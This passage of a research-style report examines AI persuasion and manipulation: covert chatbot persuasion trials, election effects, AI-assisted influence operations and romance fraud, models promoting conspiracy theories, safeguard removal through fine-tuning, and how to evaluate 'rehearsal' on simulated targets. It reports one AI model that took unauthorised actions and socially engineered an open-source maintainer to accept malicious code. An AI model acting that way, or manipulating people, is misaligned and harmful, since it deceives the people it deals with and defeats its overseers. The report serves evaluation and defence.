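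Long relationships are another gap. An AI companion that talks to Ruth every evening could learn what she responds to from hundreds of real reactions, which would be better evidence than any description of her. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen (2025) of AISI presented studies that followed people over time and found that some sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to AI that sought a relationship only moderately, so a system that aimed to create attachment might do best by holding back a little.

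People who are attached to an AI companion may confide in it more and question it less, which would make persuasion easier, but attachment alone doesn't show that their beliefs will change. Researchers could test the effect of memory directly by giving people companions for several months and randomly assigning whether each companion remembers earlier conversations. If the companions that remember became steadily more persuasive, the most likely reason would be their growing model of the individual.

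The hardest case to study is a single valuable target, such as the head of an AI company or an official who can approve a payment. A persuader could spend weeks simulating that person and would need to succeed only once. The average effect across thousands of members of the public is little evidence of the risk to such a target, because a method that fails on most people might still work very well on a few.

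AISI describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which an AI model took unauthorised actions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. These included using social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. So an AI model may pick out the person whose agreement it needs without being told to. It is unclear whether a detailed model of the maintainer would have helped, since a plausible excuse might work on almost any busy programmer.

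Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on one person, but they could look for the benefit of an individual model across many people. They could recruit a few hundred people, build a detailed model of each, and randomly give the persuader either the target's own model or that of a stranger of the same age, sex and politics. The persuader would have equally detailed information in both conditions, but it would describe the target in only one.

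## Does persuasion in experiments become manipulation in the world?

Researchers usually pay people to talk to the AI that is trying to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitude change under this kind of enforced exposure. Ruth, by contrast, can throw the charity's letter away unopened. There is little evidence so far that AI has changed mass opinion outside the laboratory, but much better evidence that it helps fraudsters, who need only a few people to listen.

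### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test of everyday influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service, with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks.

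In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view of basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. These figures are changes in the share of people who would vote the chatbot's way in a hypothetical ballot, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 opinion scale. The 1-point effect could easily be zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero and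 about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

### Why so little got through

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a policy connected to jobs, money and AI, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the arguments. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that number.

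But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for the people who had such a conversation because of the experiment, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five must come from something else.

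Timing may explain some of the difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while many people had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. The estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14 among people whose conversations offered an opening in the last 24 hours, but 0.09 for openings in the last seven days. The 24-hour group also wasn't random.

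The typical covert conversation also contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions to present it favourably. The conversations shifted their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are paying attention to the subject.

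The researchers also used a simple form of rehearsal, replaying each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of the group with the most predicted openings actually had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A system could instead rehearse what to say in its 54 words, where wording ought to matter a lot, but it still couldn't make people bring up the economy. Even if rehearsal doubled the covert effect, eight weeks of effort would move support by only about 2 points.

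Velez and colleagues argue that companies also have a commercial reason not to try this, because users notice. People in the covert group were more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. The differences were small, around 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the group trusted and used the chatbot about as much as other participants. They were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary customers would leave.

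A determined company might achieve more than the researchers did, because they told the chatbot to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation and didn't train it to be more persuasive. But a pushier chatbot is easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people noticed almost immediately. A subtler effort could still matter in a very close vote, where a true shift of 1 percentage point would turn 49.6% support into a majority.

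### Chatbots and elections

Experiments on real candidates have found larger effects, again among people who had agreed to talk. Hause Lin and colleagues published several such experiments in *Nature* in 2025. In the American trials, six-minute conversations moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. They also influenced opposing voters, for example by making Trump supporters view Kamala Harris more favourably. The effect was much smaller than the 13 points AI achieved on British policy proposals, probably because voters have firmer opinions of presidential candidates than of most policies.

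In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

Advertisements reach people who would never agree to a political conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose a conversation moves people by 4 points, but only 1% of voters agree to have one. Suppose also that an advertisement moves people by 0.2 points and reaches half of voters. The advertisement shifts average opinion by 0.1 points and the conversation by only 0.04, even though the conversation is twenty times as persuasive per person reached.

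Some voters raise politics with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. A biased answer to such a request could have much more influence than an aside about basic income, because the person wants a recommendation. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably unusually interested in it, and the views of such people tend to be the hardest to change.

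### What influence operations have achieved

Governments and private companies already use AI in covert propaganda campaigns, but there is far more evidence of what these campaigns produce than of whether they change anyone's mind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic found attracted little visible interest. In another case, a Turkish company ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Its clients could choose how many artificial views each account or post received, so a post's high view count doesn't show that any voter saw it.

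Investigators compare influence operations using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that material at level 1 stays within one community or platform, while material at level 6 triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, so a high rating doesn't show that people believed it.

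Most operations rate 1 or 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers two that rated higher, a Russian operation in Latin America with a 5 and an Iranian one with a 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

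The Russian operators seem to have controlled a research centre led by a fictional woman called Mia Clark. They also spread forged recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government's denial shows that it couldn't ignore the story, but not how many people believed the recording or whether it changed anyone's political views.

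AI's contribution to the Russian campaign was also smaller than the rating suggests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) states that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operation owed its reach to forgery and a respectable front, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tested its messages on simulated Bolivians.

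Investigators can also overestimate an operation. OpenAI originally rated the Stop News campaign a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Later research found that these partnerships were probably fictional. Operators who report to a boss or sell to a client have a strong incentive to exaggerate in the same way.

So far, AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, and one or two operations have reached large audiences. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

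### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If AI did have people's attention, it could mislead them about as easily as inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. A language model then argued for or against each participant's theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

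The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. Arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor. But people rated the model as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted the theories. The experiment had no control group, though earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else.

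The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
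| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards hardly reduced its ability to talk people into conspiracy theories. An instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut this effect by about two thirds, without making the model much worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories. The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote when it had to stick to the facts.

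GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and refused in another 15.6%. OpenAI had built a capable model that mostly wouldn't argue for the theory, while three leading models from its competitors usually would.

Neither safeguard is complete. When GPT-4o did promote a theory under the accuracy instruction, it kept 64% of its usual effect by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. Rehearsal could make this worse, because a system that drafts many accurate messages and sends the most convincing one may end up sending the most misleading one.

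Refusals are also less effective against repeated attempts. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 21% chance of cooperating on each attempt, ten attempts would give someone a 91% chance of getting at least one usable draft. The real chance is probably lower, since a model that refuses to promote a particular theory once is likely to refuse again. But a safeguard that works in most conversations may be much less effective against a program that makes thousands of attempts.

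Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had its false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. One participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails had risen from 49% to 99%, and fell to 10% after the correction. But the researchers made these corrections immediately and knew exactly what the AI had said. If a private message deceives Ruth, it may be months before anyone knows it needs correcting.

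People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. The share of participants willing to post against a theory rose by 22 percentage points after a model had argued against it. The share willing to post in favour of a theory rose by only about 9 points after Claude had successfully promoted it, and that increase could be due to chance. These were mock posts, but the results suggest that a false belief planted in a private conversation may not spread very far.

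Labelling messages as AI-generated seems to offer less protection. In an experiment on over 1,500 Americans, such labels had no effect on how persuasive political messages were, even though most people believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*).

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, choose its instructions and train it further, so the developer can't force it to stay accurate. Costello and colleagues did not test open-weight models, but in their first experiment, a model with its safeguards removed promoted conspiracy theories as readily and effectively as the standard version.

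Open-weight models are already persuasive enough for this to matter. In a separate experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. Selecting replies with a reward model could narrow that gap, since in the *Levers* experiments it helped the open Llama models much more than the commercial ones.

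An accuracy instruction is still useful for a company that wants its chatbot to be honest, whatever model it runs on. It can also prevent careless deployments from misleading people. But a determined manipulator will leave it out, so the remaining safeguards are outside the model, such as corrections, scam warnings, and bank delays on unusual payments.

Using an open-weight model also hides the operator from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the influence operations described above partly because the operators typed their plans into the companies' chatbots.

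### Romance and investment fraud

Fraud is the clearest case in which AI-assisted persuasion is already harming people. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that scammers used ChatGPT to write promotional text and advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers then pressured users to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Such scams worked long before chatbots existed, so that figure doesn't show how many of these people would have fallen for it without AI.

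Anthropic describes a larger deception, in which a Chinese company used Claude to run fake users on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The company also hired real people for video calls, so that suspicious users would see a human face. Its software tracked which users had started to suspect they were talking to a bot.

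The model rarely detected anything wrong, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. It stayed in character when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic does not report how much users spent, but the case shows that an AI can hold thousands of people's attention for many messages at a time, at least when they have joined an app hoping to meet someone.

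In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a relationship with a victim over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in South-East Asia. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, nearly always by text message. Senior staff took over when it was time to extract money. Some gangs were already using language models.

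The researchers then ran a week-long trial with 22 people who thought they were getting to know two human partners, but one partner was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. If all 22 received requests from both partners, that is about ten people versus four, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Agreeing to a request during a study is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless individually.

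These gangs already do much of what an AI would do in the full loop. Workers have to find out a target's job, family, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team uses the answers to decide whether to continue. Managers refine the scripts. A gang also has records of real conversations and knows which ended in payment. These records would probably be more useful to a fraudster than a simulated victim, since models are much better at predicting which headlines people will click when they learn from real clicks.

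Simulation would be more useful for trying something new, such as a story aimed at people in a country where the gang has never worked. But the dating-app company apparently sent Claude's replies straight to users, and there is no sign that it tested them on simulated people first. Ordinary chatbots may already be good enough for most fraud.

### One decision by one person

Rehearsal should matter most when a persuader needs a single decision from someone a lot is known about. The persuader might want an official to approve a payment, or a researcher to accept a job with an organisation that isn't what it seems. They can't test many approaches on the real person, because a failed first attempt may ruin the second. A simulation is the only way to practise on the target without the target finding out.

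A small improvement could also be worth a lot. If rehearsal raised the chance of an official approving a fraudulent £2 million payment from 5% to 7%, the fraudster would gain £40,000 on average. An improvement of that size would be hard to detect in a survey experiment. It also wouldn't matter to the fraudster if the effect faded within months.

The main obstacle is the lack of evidence that simulators can predict how a particular person will react. For example, a fraudster who rehearses on a simulated official can't tell whether the simulation was realistic until the real official replies.

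Known operations have mostly relied on false identities instead. In one case from the Anthropic report, the operators copied an activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. The contacts already trusted him, so the operators needed no special skill in choosing arguments. The Russian research centre recruited its staff in a similar way, by offering what looked like a normal job. An AI that had studied the activist's writing could imitate him better, but it would be modelling the activist rather than the people it was targeting.

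### When influence is hard to see

Tadepalli and others are reassured by the lack of visible effects. The obvious objection is that successful covert influence is hard to see. The strength of this objection depends on how likely a successful operation would be to leave public evidence.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a large, successful operation is under way. If such an operation would leave visible signs 80% of the time, finding none should reduce that estimate to 17%. If it would leave them only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

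Changing the minds of millions of people is closer to the first case. Millions of people have to see the messages, some of them will save the messages or complain about them, and the effect should eventually show up in polls or votes. People may notice such a campaign long before they learn who is behind it. Officials in Latin America, for example, were already denying the Russian stories before OpenAI named the operators. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the operators' reports to their bosses revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written those reports without ChatGPT, the connection might still be unknown.

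AI companies also see only part of what happens. Anthropic can't follow an operation once its content is published. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their poor results are weak evidence of how they would have done otherwise. In a case called Vague Focus, OpenAI found that the public posts had attracted little interest, but it didn't have enough evidence to judge the operation's private attempts to manipulate people.

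Private manipulation is closer to the second case. A fraud victim usually notices when the money is gone, but someone who has been talked into a bad decision at work may go on believing it was their own idea. The lack of visible effects is therefore fairly good evidence that covert AI persuasion hasn't yet transformed public opinion, but very weak evidence that no official has approved a contract after a month of friendly messages from an AI.

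## How the capability would be assessed

Private manipulation may leave no public trace, so evaluators have to test AI systems directly, preferably before release, instead of waiting for incidents. To assess rehearsal, they need to measure how much more persuasive a system becomes when it first tries its messages on a simulated person. The tests that AI companies and safety researchers use on new models don't measure this, though parts of them would be useful in a test that did.

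### Tests on simulated targets

In the cheapest tests, one AI model tries to persuade another. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each talk to a simulated voter and try to reverse its attitude. The researchers, most of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported success rates from 82% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 99% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

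These rates are less alarming than they sound because the researchers counted any shift above zero as a success, so a voter that moved slightly counted as much as one that reversed its opinion. They also compared the voter's final opinion with its starting one, not with the opinion of a control group. Simulated targets can change their opinions in response to mere repetition, so a persuader that offered no arguments might also have scored well.

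The models ranked very differently in a second test, which measured whether they could manipulate the simulated voter's vote. Doubao went from last to first, with a success rate of 94%, and Claude fell from joint first to seventh. The rank correlation between the ten models' success rates in the two tests is only about 0.1. It rises to about 0.5 if we rank the models in the first test by the average size of the shift, so counting every shift as a success, whatever its size, loses useful information.

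The results also depend heavily on the model that plays the target. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. This reduced the average shift by about 60% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one. It also changed which of the same eight persuaders looked most dangerous. Against the larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to seventh, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from sixth to first.

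Low scores are no more reliable, because a model can do badly on a test of manipulation and still persuade people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation with MakeMeSay, a word game devised by OpenAI. The model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without saying it first, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Against the small model Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it played badly even though the game is simple. But when Costello and colleagues told Grok 4, which had also scored low, to promote conspiracy theories to real people, it raised their belief in the theories by 20.9 points.

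Tests on simulated targets are still useful for finding sudden changes between versions of a model, and for topics too harmful to test on real people. But they are a particularly poor way to assess rehearsal. A system that rehearses on one language model and is tested on a similar one could score very well by exploiting faults the two models share.

### Ratings of written arguments

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a persuasion test called ChangeMyView. OpenAI had its models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit community in the Zurich experiment. Human raters then scored how persuasive these replies and existing human replies were. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI placed its best models at the time around the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers, below the 95th percentile,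 which it treated as clearly superhuman.

The raters were judging arguments about somebody else's opinion, so none of them had to change their own mind. A rater may admire an argument that wouldn't persuade the person it was meant for. The human ratings that Liu, Yen and colleagues used to test their audience simulator had a similar weakness. The Zurich researchers measured persuasion more directly by counting the deltas that posters awarded.

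A percentile also shows how a model ranks, but not how far it moves people. If most human replies are equally weak, a slightly better model will rank very high. Once a model is near the 100th percentile, the test can't register further improvement. The ChangeMyView test would be more useful as a cheap first check on rehearsal. Raters could compare the draft that a simulated target chose with one picked at random from the same set. If the raters didn't prefer the simulator's choices, an evaluator could abandon that simulator.

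### Willingness to persuade

Some researchers test whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things, rather than whether it would succeed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, created the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test this. As Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, trials on people are expensive and often unethical for such topics, while simulations are too unrealistic to show whether anyone would change their mind. Their test avoids both problems because it doesn't measure belief change.

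The test covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The model under test is told to persuade a user simulated by a second model. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The simulated user only has to keep the conversation going, so it doesn't matter much if that user is too easy to convince.

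In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, one of the most cautious models, attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the most clearly harmful topics. Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, so an evaluator who tested only the high setting would have thought the model much safer.

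A refusal rate describes a model with its safeguards in place. When Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further to remove its restrictions, it almost never refused. The test also covers only one of the tasks that rehearsal requires, which is writing the message. A model might refuse to write a message recruiting for a violent group but agree to play a hesitant recruit, or to pick which of twenty existing messages would most convince the recruit. A test of whether a model is willing to rehearse persuasion should check all three tasks.

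### Trials on people

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran one of the broadest studies of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy or chose between two investment funds or two health supplements. They gave an opinion before and after the task, then had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

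Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side in two of the three groups, with the same hidden goal in both. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one group, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the other. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to an AI. The study therefore measures how much more persuasive the AI was than one-sided written arguments, which are harder to beat than the neutral conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues used.

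The researchers reported most results as odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 people who read the cards change sides, and 33 of 100 who talk to the AI do. The odds of changing sides are 20 to 80 in the first group and 33 to 67 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2. An odds ratio is less informative than an average shift in points, because someone who moves from 49 to 51 has changed sides but someone who moves from 5 to 45 hasn't.

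The AI did best on investments, less well on policy and worst on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs that people already leaned towards less than the cards did. Results in India also usually differed from those in the two Western countries. A company that tested its model only on British policy debates could easily miss a danger to Indian investors.

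Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false promises. It found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. But Gemini usually had similar effects on people with or without the instructions. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because they annoyed people or because Gemini used them more on people who were already resisting.

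Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict whether manipulation will succeed. Rehearsal could make the count a better predictor. A model that doesn't rehearse may use guilt on someone who hates being made to feel guilty, but one with an accurate simulation could use guilt only on the people it works on. The study didn't test this, because it varied Gemini's instructions without letting it try out its replies first.

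### A trial that isolates rehearsal

Evaluators could measure how much rehearsal adds to a model's persuasiveness by randomly assigning people to five groups. Everyone except the control group would talk to the same model about the same topics.

| Group | How the system chooses each reply |
|---|---|
| Control | It chats about a neutral topic and doesn't try to persuade |
| Plain | It writes one persuasive reply and sends it |
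| Random | It writes twenty varied replies and sends one at random |
| General | It writes twenty and sends the one that a simulated typical participant finds most convincing |
| Personal | It writes twenty and sends the one that a simulation of this participant finds most convincing |

The personal simulation would use data that participants had agreed to provide, such as survey answers and an interview.

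The random group matters because asking a model for twenty different replies changes what it writes. Some replies will be more original than its usual one, and some will be worse. Comparing only the plain and personal groups would mix the effect of greater variety with the effect of choosing well.

Suppose average agreement after the conversation is 50 in the control group, 60 in the plain group, 59.5 in the random group, 61 in the general group and 61.3 in the personal group. Four comparisons then separate the causes:

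- **Plain minus control** is the model's persuasive effect without rehearsal, 10 points.
- **Random minus plain** is the effect of asking for variety, which here costs half a point.
- **General minus random** is the gain from choosing by simulation, 1.5 points.
- **Personal minus general** is the gain from modelling the individual, 0.3 points.

The last three add up to 1.3 points, which is what a persuader would gain by adding the whole procedure to a plain model.

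The groups must not differ in other ways. The model that writes the drafts shouldn't see the personal data in any group, or the personal group would get better drafts as well as better selection among them. All replies need the same length limit, since a simulated target may prefer long replies and longer replies contain more claims. Every reply should arrive after the same delay, because running simulations takes time and people may react to a slow partner.

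Twenty drafts may be too few to show what a determined persuader could do. Evaluators could divide the general group further, giving some people the best of 20 drafts and others the best of 1,000. If the best of 1,000 scored higher in simulation but persuaded real people less, that would be direct evidence of overoptimisation.

### How many people it would take

The differences that matter most are likely to be small, so the trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

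n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people. Here δ is the difference between two groups in points, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of people's final opinions after adjusting for their starting opinions. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection. With a σ of 20 points, the formula gives these group sizes:

| True difference (points) | People per group |
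|---|---|
| 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,570 |
| 1 | 6,300 |
| 0.6 | 17,400 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of participants needed. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand can greatly reduce that number. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and correlate at 0.75 with starting opinions, adjusting for the starting opinions reduces the standard deviation to about 20. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take about 6,300 people per group instead of 14,100.

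The trial would involve 25,700 people, split into four groups of 6,300 and a control group of 500. The control group can be small because the plain model should beat it by about ten points. At Barnes's estimate of $3.33 per conversation, the trial would cost about $86,000, plus the cost of collecting personal data. A large AI company or a government institute could afford that, and the *Levers* experiments involved about three times as many people.

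Even this trial might miss the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose replies from commercial models, the combined estimate of the gain was only 0.6 points. But in a trial of this size, the margin of error on a difference between two large groups would be about 0.7 points, so a result of zero would still make a gain of 1 point or more unlikely. Evaluators should also include an open-weight model, since reward-model selection helped the Llama models more.

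A small trial can't offer the same reassurance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people that found no significant difference in manipulative ability between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average, but the study was too small to show whether the increase was real. Only 421 of the participants talked to a chatbot, or about 210 per model if the two groups were equal. By the formula above, a study with groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 5.5 points or more. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the newer model was more manipulative.

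### Lasting effects, real actions and consent

Researchers should contact participants again after a month or more to measure how much of the model's total effect remains. This follow-up is unlikely to show whether the extra effect of rehearsal lasts. In the contest with experts, about 15% of AI's effect remained after ten months. If a 1-point gain from rehearsal faded in the same way, detecting the remaining 0.15 points would take about 280,000 people per group.

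The trial should also measure actions, since the messages that change opinions aren't always the ones that get people to act. Participants could keep a small bonus or give it to a real charity, or decide whether to sign a real petition. If 20% of one group signed and 22% of another did, detecting the difference would take about 6,500 people per group, close to the number the opinion measure already requires. The simulated target should predict the same outcome the researchers measure.

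Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and civic organisations in their study. This avoided harm to real finances or health, but participants wrongly believed some of their choices had real consequences. The researchers told them the truth afterwards, using a video and a compulsory quiz. Using real donations to ordinary charities would avoid most of this deception, and no one would lose more than a small bonus.

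Participants would need to know beforehand that an AI may try to persuade them and may use their data to choose its words. This could make them more guarded than real targets would be. Every group would get the same warning, so it shouldn't create a false difference between groups, but it might shrink a real one. Participants should be able to see and delete their profiles, and the researchers should afterwards correct any false claims the AI made.

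Suitable topics for a trial would include a town's library hours or which of two reputable charities deserves a donation. People often hold weak opinions about such things, so the results wouldn't show how easily an AI could change a firm political belief or persuade someone to hand over their savings. Evaluators shouldn't risk real harm to find out, but they could repeat the trial on several harmless topics on which opinions vary in strength, and see whether rehearsal helps less as opinions get firmer.

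The trial could also test whether rehearsal makes a system more manipulative or only more persuasive, without any additional participants. In the general and personal groups, researchers could compare the reply the system sent with the nineteen drafts it rejected, checking all of them for false claims and manipulative tactics. If 10% of all drafts contained a false claim but 20% of the sent replies did, the selection process would be favouring false claims. This comparison would miss some manipulation, such as a truthful message that exploits a private grief, so people who know the participant's profile should also read a sample.

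### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind has a formal procedure for turning such results into decisions. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected.

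The company also sets a lower alert threshold. If a model reaches it, experts study how close the model is to the main threshold, and the company prepares a response. If a model reaches the main threshold, the company may release it only after an internal body decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. That decision must rest partly on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

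Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the alert threshold for manipulation, but Google DeepMind's report on the model doesn't give the threshold's value, so outsiders can't tell what result would have reached it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again has a chapter on harmful manipulation, with sections on threat models and external testing.

Testing a model with rehearsal could change the outcome of this procedure. Suppose a company sets its alert at a persuasive effect of 14 points. A model that achieves 13 on its own would not trigger the alert, but the same model might achieve 15 if it used a simulated target to choose its replies. Simulated targets fit Google DeepMind's stated aim of giving models suitable additional software and computing power in its evaluations, so that the results reflect what other people could build.

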